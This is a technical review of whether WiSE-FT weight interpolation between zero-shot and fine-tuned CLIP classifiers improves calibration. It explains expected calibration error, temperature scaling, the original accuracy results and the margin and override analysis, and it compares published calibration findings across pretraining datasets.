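# Calibration of classifiers interpolated between zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

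## Calibration, temperature scaling and the path between two sets of weights

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks of the same shape into one by averaging their corresponding parameters. In image classification, the two networks are usually a general-purpose pretrained model and a copy of it trained further on a particular task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, named the procedure WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) and found that the averaged model is often more accurate than either network on images unlike those in the task's training set. A model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated, or the reverse, although people often say that the averaged model improves in both. Better calibration means that a model's probabilities lie closer to the frequency with which its predictions are right.

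### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of each image with its own text and lowered its similarity with the other texts.

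This yields a classifier almost for free. For each class one writes a caption such as "A photo of a lemon." and runs it through the text encoder. A new image goes through the image encoder, and its similarity to each caption, times a scale factor s, becomes the score for that class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

logit_k = s · cos(image vector, vector of caption k)

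p_k = exp(logit_k) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability. This is called "zero-shot" classification because it uses no labelled images from the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

The scale factor controls how confident the zero-shot model is. Radford and colleagues learned it during training along with the other parameters and capped it at 100. At the cap, a caption that beats its rival by 0.02 in cosine similarity gets a logit 2 higher, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable. Pretraining therefore set the model's confidence for matching an image to one of 32,768 texts, and the same factor may not suit a task with ten classes or the thousand in ImageNet.

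### Fine-tuning, and the path between the two models

The text encoder's caption vectors can be stored as the columns of a matrix W. The logits are the image vector multiplied by W, with the scale factor folded in, so the zero-shot model is an ordinary image network with a linear classifier as its last layer. Fine-tuning starts from this network and adjusts it on labelled images from the task. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned both end to end, updating every weight, and with the image encoder frozen, updating only W.

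The distribution that supplies the fine-tuning images is the reference data, here ImageNet. Shifted data come from a related but different distribution. Wortsman and colleagues used five such test sets:

- ImageNet-V2, a reproduction of the original test set
- ImageNet-R, with renditions such as paintings and sculptures
- ImageNet Sketch
- ObjectNet, with objects in varied scenes
- ImageNet-A, natural images that an older network had misclassified

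Fine-tuning tends to raise accuracy on reference data, but it can lower accuracy on shifted data and worsen calibration. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability on the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by pushing its probabilities towards 1. The network then also assigns high probabilities to its predictions on images it gets wrong.

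Write θ0 for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ1 for those of the fine-tuned model. The interpolation path is the set of all networks with weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1, for α between 0 and 1.

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights. In code the procedure is short:

```
theta_0 = weights of the zero-shot model
theta_1 = fine_tune(copy of theta_0, reference_data)

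for each parameter name k:
    theta[k] = (1 - alpha) * theta_0[k] + alpha * theta_1[k]

load theta into one network and classify as usual
```

The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either endpoint, and trying another α requires no new training.

It is a little surprising that averaging the weights works at all. When fine-tuning changes only W, the logits are linear in W, so averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the two models' logits. But a deep network is not linear in its other weights, and averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points typically gives something no better than an untrained network. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole path between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, and they connect this to earlier findings on networks that share part of their training history. This is an observation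 about these models, not a theorem. For end-to-end fine-tuning, there is therefore no formula that gives the averaged network's confidence from the confidences of its endpoints, so it has to be measured.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls below accuracy.

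Since hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, researchers group them into bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with mean confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.75, and the second has 40 with mean confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.55. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Overall mean confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 0.67, a gap that is also 0.11. The overall gap equals ECE here because both bins are overconfident. If one bin had been underconfident, ECE would have been larger than the overall gap.

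ECE is easy to compute and nearly everyone reports it, but it has serious weaknesses. Its value depends on the choice of bins, which varies between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while Oh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, used 10. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a toy example with nine predictions, in which going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two others with a single prediction each. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, on the same answers from the language model GPT-5.2. That is a hard case for binning, because the model's confidences took only a handful of round values. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to such choices, and *Evaluating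 Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites a warning that the freedom to choose bins lets an analyst fudge results, knowingly or not. Measured ECE also falls as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration is fixed, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). A difference of half a point between two papers therefore means very little, though it means somewhat more within one table that uses the same bins and test set throughout.

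Errors can also cancel inside a bin. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the scores in a bin are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. The bin contributes nothing to ECE, although every score is off by 0.15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) concludes that a lower ECE may reflect either better calibration or merely more cancellation.

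Finally, ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. A classifier with 67% accuracy that assigned a confidence of 0.67 to every image would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which predictions to check. Many papers therefore also report two other scores. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which equals the cross-entropy loss, is the mean of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the vector of probabilities and the vector that has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Lower is better for both. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) lists them among the proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

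The 100 predictions above show the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table shows only whether each prediction was right and uses a single confidence value for each group.

| Confidence on the 60 and the 40 predictions | ECE | Brier score (right or wrong) | NLL (right or wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 and 0.60 (the overconfident classifier) | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.670 |
| 0.67 and 0.67 (the same for every image) | 0 | 0.221 | 0.634 |
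| 0.75 and 0.55 (correct for each group) | 0 | 0.212 | 0.613 |

ECE cannot distinguish the last two rows. The other two scores can, but they also improve when a classifier becomes more accurate. An averaged model that is right more often will tend to have a lower NLL even if its calibration has not improved. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* therefore recommends splitting the Brier score and using only the component that measures miscalibration.

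### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a remedy for overconfidence that takes very little computation, so any claim about the calibration of averaged weights has to be judged against it. It divides all the logits of a finished model by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while dividing them by T = 2 gives about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

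Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes. If logit i is larger than logit j, it is still larger after both are divided by the same positive T, and the softmax preserves order. Each image therefore keeps the same predicted class at every T, so temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove a converse, that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that leaves the predicted class unchanged in every case. They also show that a higher temperature always lowers the confidence.

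One chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled data held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro show that this T is unique as long as the model misclassifies at least one example in that set. If it makes no errors, the best temperature is zero and the model becomes fully certain, which is a real danger with small sets. They also discuss choosing the T at which mean confidence equals accuracy, which removes the overall gap but can leave gaps in individual bins.

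Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error by adjusting a single parameter. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it cut the ECE of a network fine-tuned to recognise bird species from 9.19% to 1.85%, and that of a 110-layer network on the CIFAR-100 images from 16.53% to 1.26%. If weight averaging improves calibration only by lowering overall confidence, it has no calibration benefit that temperature scaling lacks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that differences in overall confidence, which temperature scaling removes, can hide other differences in calibration between models.

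Two temperatures are easy to confuse in CLIP. The scale factor s is already part of the logits. To correct calibration, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) divides these scaled logits by a second temperature, T.

The choice of data for fitting T also matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues assumed that this data and the test data share one distribution, which is false under distribution shift. In practice, T would be fitted on reference data and may be wrong for the shifted images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that for zero-shot CLIP such a temperature carried over well and lowered calibration error even on ImageNet-A, which did not happen for the other models compared. Fitting T on the shifted test data requires labels that a user normally lacks, but it is a useful diagnostic because it shows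 how much error remains once a single temperature has corrected the overall confidence level as well as it can. If an averaged model is better calibrated than the fine-tuned model when each has a temperature fitted on reference data, but not when each has its own temperature fitted on the shifted data, then its overall confidence level transfers better, but its confidence is no better at separating hard images from easy ones.

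In principle, averaging can do more than a temperature, because it lowers confidence mainly where the endpoints disagree. Suppose there are two classes and only the last layer has changed, so that the logits average exactly. If the zero-shot logits for an image are (2, 0) and the fine-tuned logits are (0, 3), the models disagree, with confidences of 0.88 and 0.95. At α = 0.5 the logits are (1, 1.5) and the confidence drops to 0.62. If the fine-tuned logits were (3, 0) instead, the models would agree, and the average would have a confidence of 0.92, between the two. If a model is likely to be wrong on the images where the endpoints disagree, the lower confidence there is an improvement that no single temperature can reproduce.

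In the same example, suppose we apply a temperature before averaging by dividing only the fine-tuned logits by 2, so that (0, 3) becomes (0, 1.5). The average is now (1, 0.75), which flips the predicted class. Each model's own prediction is unchanged, but the fine-tuned logits contribute less to the average. Calibrating the endpoints first can therefore raise or lower the accuracy of the average, whereas calibrating the finished average does not change it.

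### Two ways for overconfidence to shrink

Overconfidence is a difference, so it changes whenever either term does. For any two models on the same test set:

change in overconfidence = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

Suppose the fine-tuned model has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60 on a shifted test set, while the averaged model has a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.66. Overconfidence falls from 0.20 to 0.14 entirely because accuracy rises. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy, so any improvement it brings comes from the change in confidence. If a paper reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence, readers can't tell how much of an improvement in calibration came from accuracy and how much from confidence.

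ECE also does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet and report an accuracy of 80.4% and an ECE of 0.213 for the WiSE-FT average on ImageNet's own test images, against an ECE of 0.088 for the fine-tuned model. Confidence never exceeds 1, so overconfident bins can contribute at most the error rate, 0.196, to the ECE. At least some of the 0.213 must come from bins where the averaged model was underconfident. Averaging could therefore reduce a model's overconfidence and still worsen its calibration.

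On the five shifted test sets, Oh and colleagues report a mean ECE of 0.084 for the zero-shot model, 0.219 for the fine-tuned model and 0.176 for the average. With temperature scaling the figures are 0.075, 0.163 and 0.153. Meanwhile accuracy on these sets rose from 57.5% for the fine-tuned model to 63.5% for the average. One small table thus raises all the questions that the claim about calibration has to answer:

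1. Is there a gain, and against which endpoint? Here the average has a lower error than the fine-tuned model and about twice the error of the zero-shot model.
2. Does the gain survive temperature scaling? Here the advantage over the fine-tuned model shrinks from 0.042 to 0.010.
3. Does better calibration cause the higher accuracy, or is it a by-product? Rescaling a finished model cannot change its accuracy, so a causal role would have to run through the relative scale of the two endpoints before they are mixed. And the accuracy gain of 6 points is larger than the whole drop in ECE.

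## The original WiSE-FT experiments: accuracy and confidence along the path

Wortsman and colleagues presented WiSE-FT at CVPR 2022. They measured accuracy at 21 points along the interpolation path but did not measure calibration at any of them. They studied the confidence of the two endpoints using the margin between the two largest logits, and only for the version of the method that fine-tunes the last layer.

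The experiments used two sizes of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14@336px, which takes images 336 pixels wide. Wortsman and colleagues trained the end-to-end version on ImageNet for 10 epochs (passes through the training set) at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵. For the last-layer version, they tried 64 random settings under each of four regularisation schemes and kept the linear classifier that was most accurate on ImageNet. They then varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and tested every model on ImageNet and the five shifted sets.

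### Accuracy along the path

The table gives accuracy in percent at five of the 21 points. "Shifted" is the mean over the five shifted sets.

| Model and version | Test data | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, end to end | Shifted | 58.1 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16, end to end | ImageNet | 68.3 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
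| ViT-B/16, last layer | Shifted | 58.4 | 60.7 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| ViT-B/16, last layer | ImageNet | 68.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end to end | Shifted | 73.3 | 77.1 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, end to end | ImageNet | 76.6 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.2 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, last layer | Shifted | 73.4 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| ViT-L/14@336px, last layer | ImageNet | 76.6 | 80.8 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

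(The zero-shot model is the same in both versions, yet its shifted accuracy differs by 0.1 to 0.3 points between them, so differences of a few tenths mean little.)

With end-to-end fine-tuning, the midpoint beats the fine-tuned model on shifted data by 9.2 points for ViT-B/16 and 8.3 for ViT-L/14@336px. It beats the zero-shot model by 4.9 and 3.6 points. The gain over the fine-tuned model is larger partly because that endpoint is weak. Wortsman and colleagues found that using a tenth of the learning rate when fine-tuning ViT-B/16 for 10 epochs changed accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. The gain therefore depends a lot on how aggressively the model was fine-tuned. However, none of the other settings they tried beat the curve produced by averaging, except for another form of weight averaging.

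Accuracy under distribution shift peaks closer to the zero-shot end of the path than ImageNet accuracy does. For ViT-B/16, shifted accuracy peaks at α = 0.40 and ImageNet accuracy at about 0.70. For the larger model, the peaks are at 0.35 and about 0.65. For both models, using the shifted test labels to choose the best α would add only 0.5 points to the shifted accuracy at α = 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

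Results varied widely across the five sets included in the mean. On ImageNet-A, end-to-end fine-tuning lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy from 49.8% to 36.7%, while the midpoint reached 52.2%. On ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduces ImageNet, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 61.9% to 70.9%, and the midpoint reached 72.8%.

A useful baseline picks a model at random for each image, using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the zero-shot model otherwise. Its expected accuracy lies on the straight line between the endpoints' accuracies. For ViT-B/16 at α = 0.5, this is 56.0% on shifted data, and the averaged model is 7 points more accurate. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the interpolated model's accuracy was on or above the line for every α, and higher than both endpoints for some α.

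The midpoint, α = 0.5, does not always beat both endpoints. BASIC-L, a larger model trained on images and text, scored 84.1% on the shifted sets with its zero-shot weights, 76.3% with its fine-tuned weights and 83.4% at the midpoint. Its best score, 85.0%, came with α between 0.10 and 0.20.

Results also conflict on tasks where the zero-shot model is poor. On iWildCam, where the task is to identify species in camera-trap photographs from new locations, Wortsman and colleagues report macro F1 (precision and recall combined, then averaged over classes) of 15.5 for zero-shot CLIP, 39.9 for the fine-tuned model and 46.1 for the midpoint. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied the same midpoint to several fine-tuning methods. It helped all of them on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but on iWildCam the fine-tuned models did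 better without it. Although that paper proposes a rival method, its comparison is a reason not to treat the iWildCam gain as settled.

### Which model wins when they disagree

Because the logits average exactly in the last-layer version, whenever the endpoints disagree on an image, one can see which endpoint determined the averaged model's prediction. Wortsman and colleagues say that the zero-shot model "overrides" the fine-tuned one if the two disagree and the averaged model's prediction matches the zero-shot model's, and that it is overridden if the prediction matches the fine-tuned model's.

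The logits determine this directly. Let z be the zero-shot logits and f the fine-tuned logits for one image, and suppose that the zero-shot model predicts class a and the fine-tuned model class b. At α = 0.5, class a beats class b in the average when

z_a − z_b > f_b − f_a.

So the combined prediction is the choice of the model whose top class has the larger logit lead over the other model's top class. With two classes, this lead is the margin, the gap between a model's largest and second-largest logits. With more classes, the lead is at least as large as the margin, because the other model's choice may rank below second. Occasionally, a third class has a higher combined logit than either model's choice.

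Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence by the margin. They explain that they avoided criteria based on probabilities, such as those in Guo and colleagues' work on calibration, because the method averages quantities before the softmax. The fine-tuned classifier had a larger average margin than the zero-shot model on ImageNet, but a smaller one on the test sets with distribution shift.

The override counts show the same pattern except on ImageNet-V2. That exception fits the explanation fairly well given the accuracies of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. These figures are for ViT-L/14@336px with only the last layer fine-tuned.

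| Test set | Zero-shot accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Does the zero-shot model override more often than it is overridden? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | No |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | No |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | Yes |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | Yes |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | Yes |

On all six sets, the endpoint that is correct more often when the two disagree is also the more accurate one overall. The zero-shot model generally does better on shifted data, but the fine-tuned model does better on ImageNet-V2.

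The two endpoints also have to make different mistakes for the average to correct any. Wortsman and colleagues counted the images that exactly one endpoint classifies correctly. For comparison, they trained two linear classifiers on different halves of ImageNet. Although the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share an image encoder, they differed more from each other than the two comparison classifiers did, on both reference and shifted data.

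This account of why averaging works is plausible but has two gaps. A mean margin over a whole test set includes the easy images on which the endpoints agree, and those are irrelevant to which model prevails in a disagreement. The override count is based on disagreements, but it doesn't record which model was right. A model could prevail in most disagreements on a test set where it is slightly more accurate, and still prevail in many where it is wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) later sorted images by which endpoint was right, and found that the fine-tuned model dominated the average even where it was wrong and the pretrained model was right.

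Other evidence suggests that relative confidence is an imperfect guide to which model to trust. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, set the mixing weight separately for each image. They collected the training images that the zero-shot model gets wrong, and gave the fine-tuned model more weight on test images close to that collection. On the same five shifted sets, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary averages. There would have been little room for this improvement if the logits already weighted each model correctly on each image.

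The margin and override analysis also covers only last-layer fine-tuning, where the method helps less. For ViT-L/14@336px, the midpoint beats the fine-tuned model on shifted data by 3.3 points with last-layer fine-tuning and by 8.3 with end-to-end fine-tuning. For the end-to-end version, Wortsman and colleagues rely on the earlier findings about networks with a shared training history. They describe two open problems: exactly how error varies along the path, and how error on reference data relates to error on shifted data.

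### Why a margin is not calibration

Calibration compares a predicted probability with how often the prediction is right. A margin is neither a probability nor a frequency, so a model can have larger margins where it is more accurate and still be poorly calibrated.

First, the margin between the top two logits does not determine the model's confidence. With two classes, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. With 1,000 classes, the same margin gives about 0.88 if the other 998 logits are far below the top two, but e² / (e² + 999), or less than 0.01, if they all tie with the runner-up. The margin also depends on the scale of the logits, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles it without making the model more accurate.

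Second, Wortsman and colleagues compared the two models' margins with each other but did not compare either model's margins with its accuracy. Suppose that on a shifted test set the zero-shot model had a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.73, and the fine-tuned model had a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.72. The more confident model would also be more accurate, as their account requires, but both would be overconfident by at least 0.20.

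The scale of the two endpoints' margins is also partly arbitrary. The search that produced the linear classifier included weight decay and label smoothing (training towards targets slightly below certainty), which both tend to keep logits small. Wortsman and colleagues chose the classifier for its ImageNet accuracy, so the size of its logits was a by-product of that choice. Other settings with nearly the same accuracy could have produced noticeably different margins.

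The WiSE-FT paper reports no ECE for any model on the path, in either the main text or the appendices. Its closest claim about calibration is a remark in the related work discussion that averaging outputs usually gives better-calibrated uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. That remark cites earlier studies of conventional ensembles, which Wortsman and colleagues contrast with their own pair of models trained on different data. The original experiments therefore provide no evidence that WiSE-FT improves calibration, and that claim needs support from later measurements. An appendix to *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* argues that better calibration of the fine-tuned model improves WiSE-FT's accuracy. The original paper doesn't test this, but it does include several relevant details about logit scale.

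### How the logits came to be on comparable scales

Averaging works only if the two sets of logits are of roughly similar size. The zero-shot matrix W already includes CLIP's scale factor. Without it, the zero-shot logits would be raw cosine similarities, which are far too small to have much effect when averaged with a fine-tuned model's logits.

For end-to-end fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues initialised the last layer with this scaled matrix and trained without a separate temperature, still normalising the image vectors to length 1. Fine-tuning therefore began at exactly the zero-shot model's confidence and could raise it only by lengthening the columns of W or changing the angles between them and the image vectors. It also meant that there was no separate temperature to average when they averaged the weights.

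For CLIP, the endpoints shared a scale at the start of end-to-end fine-tuning, and Wortsman and colleagues recalibrated neither before mixing. For ALIGN, a similar model trained on a different collection of images and texts, however, they calibrated the zero-shot weights by temperature scaling on the ImageNet training set before interpolating. This was sound because the zero-shot model had not been trained on those images' labels. The midpoint then scored 78.4% on the shifted sets, against 74.6% for the zero-shot model and 75.0% for the fine-tuned one. They report no ALIGN run without temperature scaling, so its contribution is unknown.

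How much could such a step matter? For the last-layer version, the accuracy table nearly answers this. Suppose we multiply the fine-tuned logits by a positive constant c before averaging. Then

(1 − α)·z + α·c·f = k·[(1 − β)·z + β·f], where k = 1 − α + α·c and β = α·c / k.

The factor k changes the confidence but not the predicted class, so the predictions are the same as those of the ordinary average at mixing coefficient β. Halving the fine-tuned logits at α = 0.5 gives β = 1/3, and doubling them gives β = 2/3. In the full results for the last-layer version, moving from 0.5 to either value changes accuracy under distribution shift by no more than about one percentage point for either model. Fine-tuned logits that were twice too large would therefore have reduced this accuracy very little at α = 0.5.

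This argument covers only averages of logits and only a single constant applied to all images, but it explains why output averages can do well without calibration if α can be chosen freely. Wortsman and colleagues compared output and weight averages for end-to-end fine-tuned CLIP and found a favourable trend for both, although the output average takes twice the computation. They observe that output averages can ease the trade-off between reference and shifted accuracy without calibration, whereas other work first calibrates both models on reference data.

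The WiSE-FT experiments also included averaging the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two EfficientNets, convolutional networks trained independently by other researchers. Their architecture differs from CLIP's, so their weights can't be averaged with CLIP's, and their logits need not be on the same scale. Averaging the outputs still improved accuracy on shifted data by 13.6 points for the smaller EfficientNet and 6.9 for the larger one, with no loss on ImageNet.

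The mixing coefficient mattered more here, at least on some sets. On ImageNet Sketch, the larger EfficientNet alone scored 47.6% and zero-shot CLIP about 61%. The average scored 53.4% with three quarters of the weight on the EfficientNet, well below CLIP alone, and 63.4% with half the weight on it. The EfficientNet may keep large margins on sketches it misclassifies, so that its prediction overrides CLIP's too often until its weight is reduced. These experiments did not measure this directly, but if it is right, overconfidence on shifted data lowers accuracy when the mixing coefficient is badly chosen.

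### When weight averages and output averages coincide

Much of the theory about averaging models is about averaging their outputs, which is easier to analyse than averaging their weights. An appendix by Wortsman and colleagues gives a condition under which that theory also applies to weights. Here f(θ) denotes the logits that a network with weights θ produces for a given image, and ∇f(θ0) denotes their gradient at the zero-shot weights θ0, which is the rate at which the logits change as each weight changes.

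Averaging the weights gives the same logits as averaging the outputs if f(θ) = f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ − θ0) for every θ on the interpolation path (Proposition 1).

The proof takes three steps.

1. On the path, θ(α) − θ0 = α·(θ1 − θ0). Putting this into the assumption gives f(θ(α)) = f(θ0) + α·∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ1 − θ0).
2. The fine-tuned weights θ1 are also on the path, so the assumption applies to them and gives ∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ1 − θ0) = f(θ1) − f(θ0).
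3. Substituting the second line into the first gives f(θ(α)) = (1 − α)·f(θ0) + α·f(θ1), which is the output average.

Last-layer fine-tuning satisfies the condition exactly, while end-to-end fine-tuning satisfies it at best approximately. Wortsman and colleagues cite evidence that a linear approximation gets more accurate late in training, which resembles fine-tuning, but they also report a difference between the two kinds of average in practice.

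A small calculation shows where a difference comes from. Suppose that the encoder's image vector were itself linear in the encoder's weights, moving from g0 to g1 as α goes from 0 to 1, while the last layer moves from W0 to W1. The logits are the product of the two, and the output average minus the weight average works out as

α·(1 − α)·(g1 − g0)ᵀ(W1 − W0).

The gap is zero if fine-tuning changes only one of the two parts. If it changes both, the gap grows with the product of the two changes, so it is small after gentle fine-tuning but may not be after aggressive fine-tuning. A real encoder adds further terms because it is not linear in its own weights.

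Where the proposition holds exactly, everything computed from the logits carries over, including predictions, confidence, ECE, and the effect of any temperature. This applies only to averaging logits, not softmax probabilities. With the earlier endpoint logits of (2, 0) and (0, 3), averaging the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.54, while averaging the logits gives 0.62. In the last-layer experiments, averaging probabilities was about as accurate as averaging weights, but their calibration may still differ.

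Where the proposition holds only approximately, it is safer to carry over accuracy results than calibration results from output averages to weight averages. Suppose the weight average's logits were 0.8 times the output average's on every image. The two models would make identical predictions and so have the same accuracy, but the weight average would be less confident, as if a temperature of 1.25 had been applied to it. Similar accuracy therefore can't establish similar calibration, and a calibration result for output averages is only a hypothesis about end-to-end WiSE-FT until someone measures the calibration of the weight-averaged network.

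## How well calibrated zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP are before they are mixed

The effect of WiSE-FT on calibration depends on how the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are miscalibrated. If the fine-tuned model is badly overconfident and the zero-shot model is not, most mixtures of the two will look better calibrated than the fine-tuned model. Published findings on the calibration of both models conflict, partly because researchers tested different CLIP models.

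### Zero-shot CLIP

In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared the ECE and error rate of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. It found that CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet, even though it was the only family not trained on ImageNet labels.

*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023. It tested nine public replications of CLIP. Seven were trained on LAION, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, and had a mean ECE of 3.2% to 6.7% across three datasets. The other two, smaller networks trained on roughly 12 and 15 million pairs, had an ECE of almost 27%.

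Fitting one temperature per model on ImageNet and reusing it on the other datasets, with different captions, removed much of this error. ECE fell to between 1.4% and 3.1% for the LAION models and to 6.2% and 7.6% for the other two. Fitting a separate temperature for each dataset, which requires labels from that dataset, lowered ECE further, to 0.7–1.7% and 2.6–3.3% respectively. For the two models whose temperatures the paper plots, the best values were about 1.35 and 1.55, so the confidence scale from pretraining made both overconfident. Each model's best temperature was nearly the same for tasks with 10 classes as for tasks with 1,000.

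Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023) largely reconcile the two findings in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers and point out that the 2021 result came mainly from OpenAI's models, which were trained on the 400 million pairs in WIT. Models trained on LAION tended to cluster separately, and those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of it were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers.

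The table shows results from their expanded study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*. It gives ECE in percent on variants of ImageNet, before and after temperature scaling on ImageNet validation images. MetaCLIP and DFN are datasets filtered from web data.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16, before | ViT-B/16, after | ViT-L/14, before | ViT-L/14, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
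| WIT | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 13 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| LAION-2B | 13 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| DFN-2B | 12 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

ECE ranges from 5% to 17% before scaling and from 4% to 8% afterwards, so most of the difference between pretraining sets is in overall confidence. More data doesn't reliably help. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs improved the larger model's raw ECE but left the smaller one's unchanged. Caption wording mattered much less than the pretraining data. Seven sets of captions for the WIT-trained ViT-B/16 gave an ECE of 5% to 7%.

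Wortsman and colleagues used OpenAI's models in their main experiments, so they started from some of the better calibrated zero-shot models. Someone who applies WiSE-FT to a LAION model starts from a zero-shot model that is probably already overconfident.

### What fine-tuning does to calibration

In Oh and colleagues' experiment with one model, fine-tuning more than doubled the mean ECE on shifted data. The two papers by Tu and colleagues cover many more models but contradict each other. According to the first, fine-tuned CLIP models tend to have "higher classification accuracy and lower calibration error". According to the second, accuracy rises but so does calibration error, on every test set.

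The word "lower" in the first paper is probably a slip, because the second wording fits the rest of both papers much better. Both describe a trade-off between calibration and classification, and there would be no trade-off if both improved. Both also mention that some fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts, which would hardly be worth mentioning if that were usually the case. The papers show these results only as scatter plots and don't tabulate the fine-tuned models' ECE, so there are no exact figures to confirm this reading.

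The sets of models also differ, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal. The first paper has 32 fine-tuned models and the second has 44, including some fine-tuned with methods that train only a few parameters. The second paper finds that several such methods preserve calibration, so adding them should have made fine-tuning look less harmful. It also adds 25 zero-shot models trained on subsets of another web collection, which changes the baseline but not how fine-tuning affects a given model.

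Differences in zero-shot calibration could explain the exceptions, though neither paper tests this. An OpenAI model with an ECE of 5% has little room to improve, while a LAION model at 17% could become better calibrated simply because fine-tuning changes its confidence scale.

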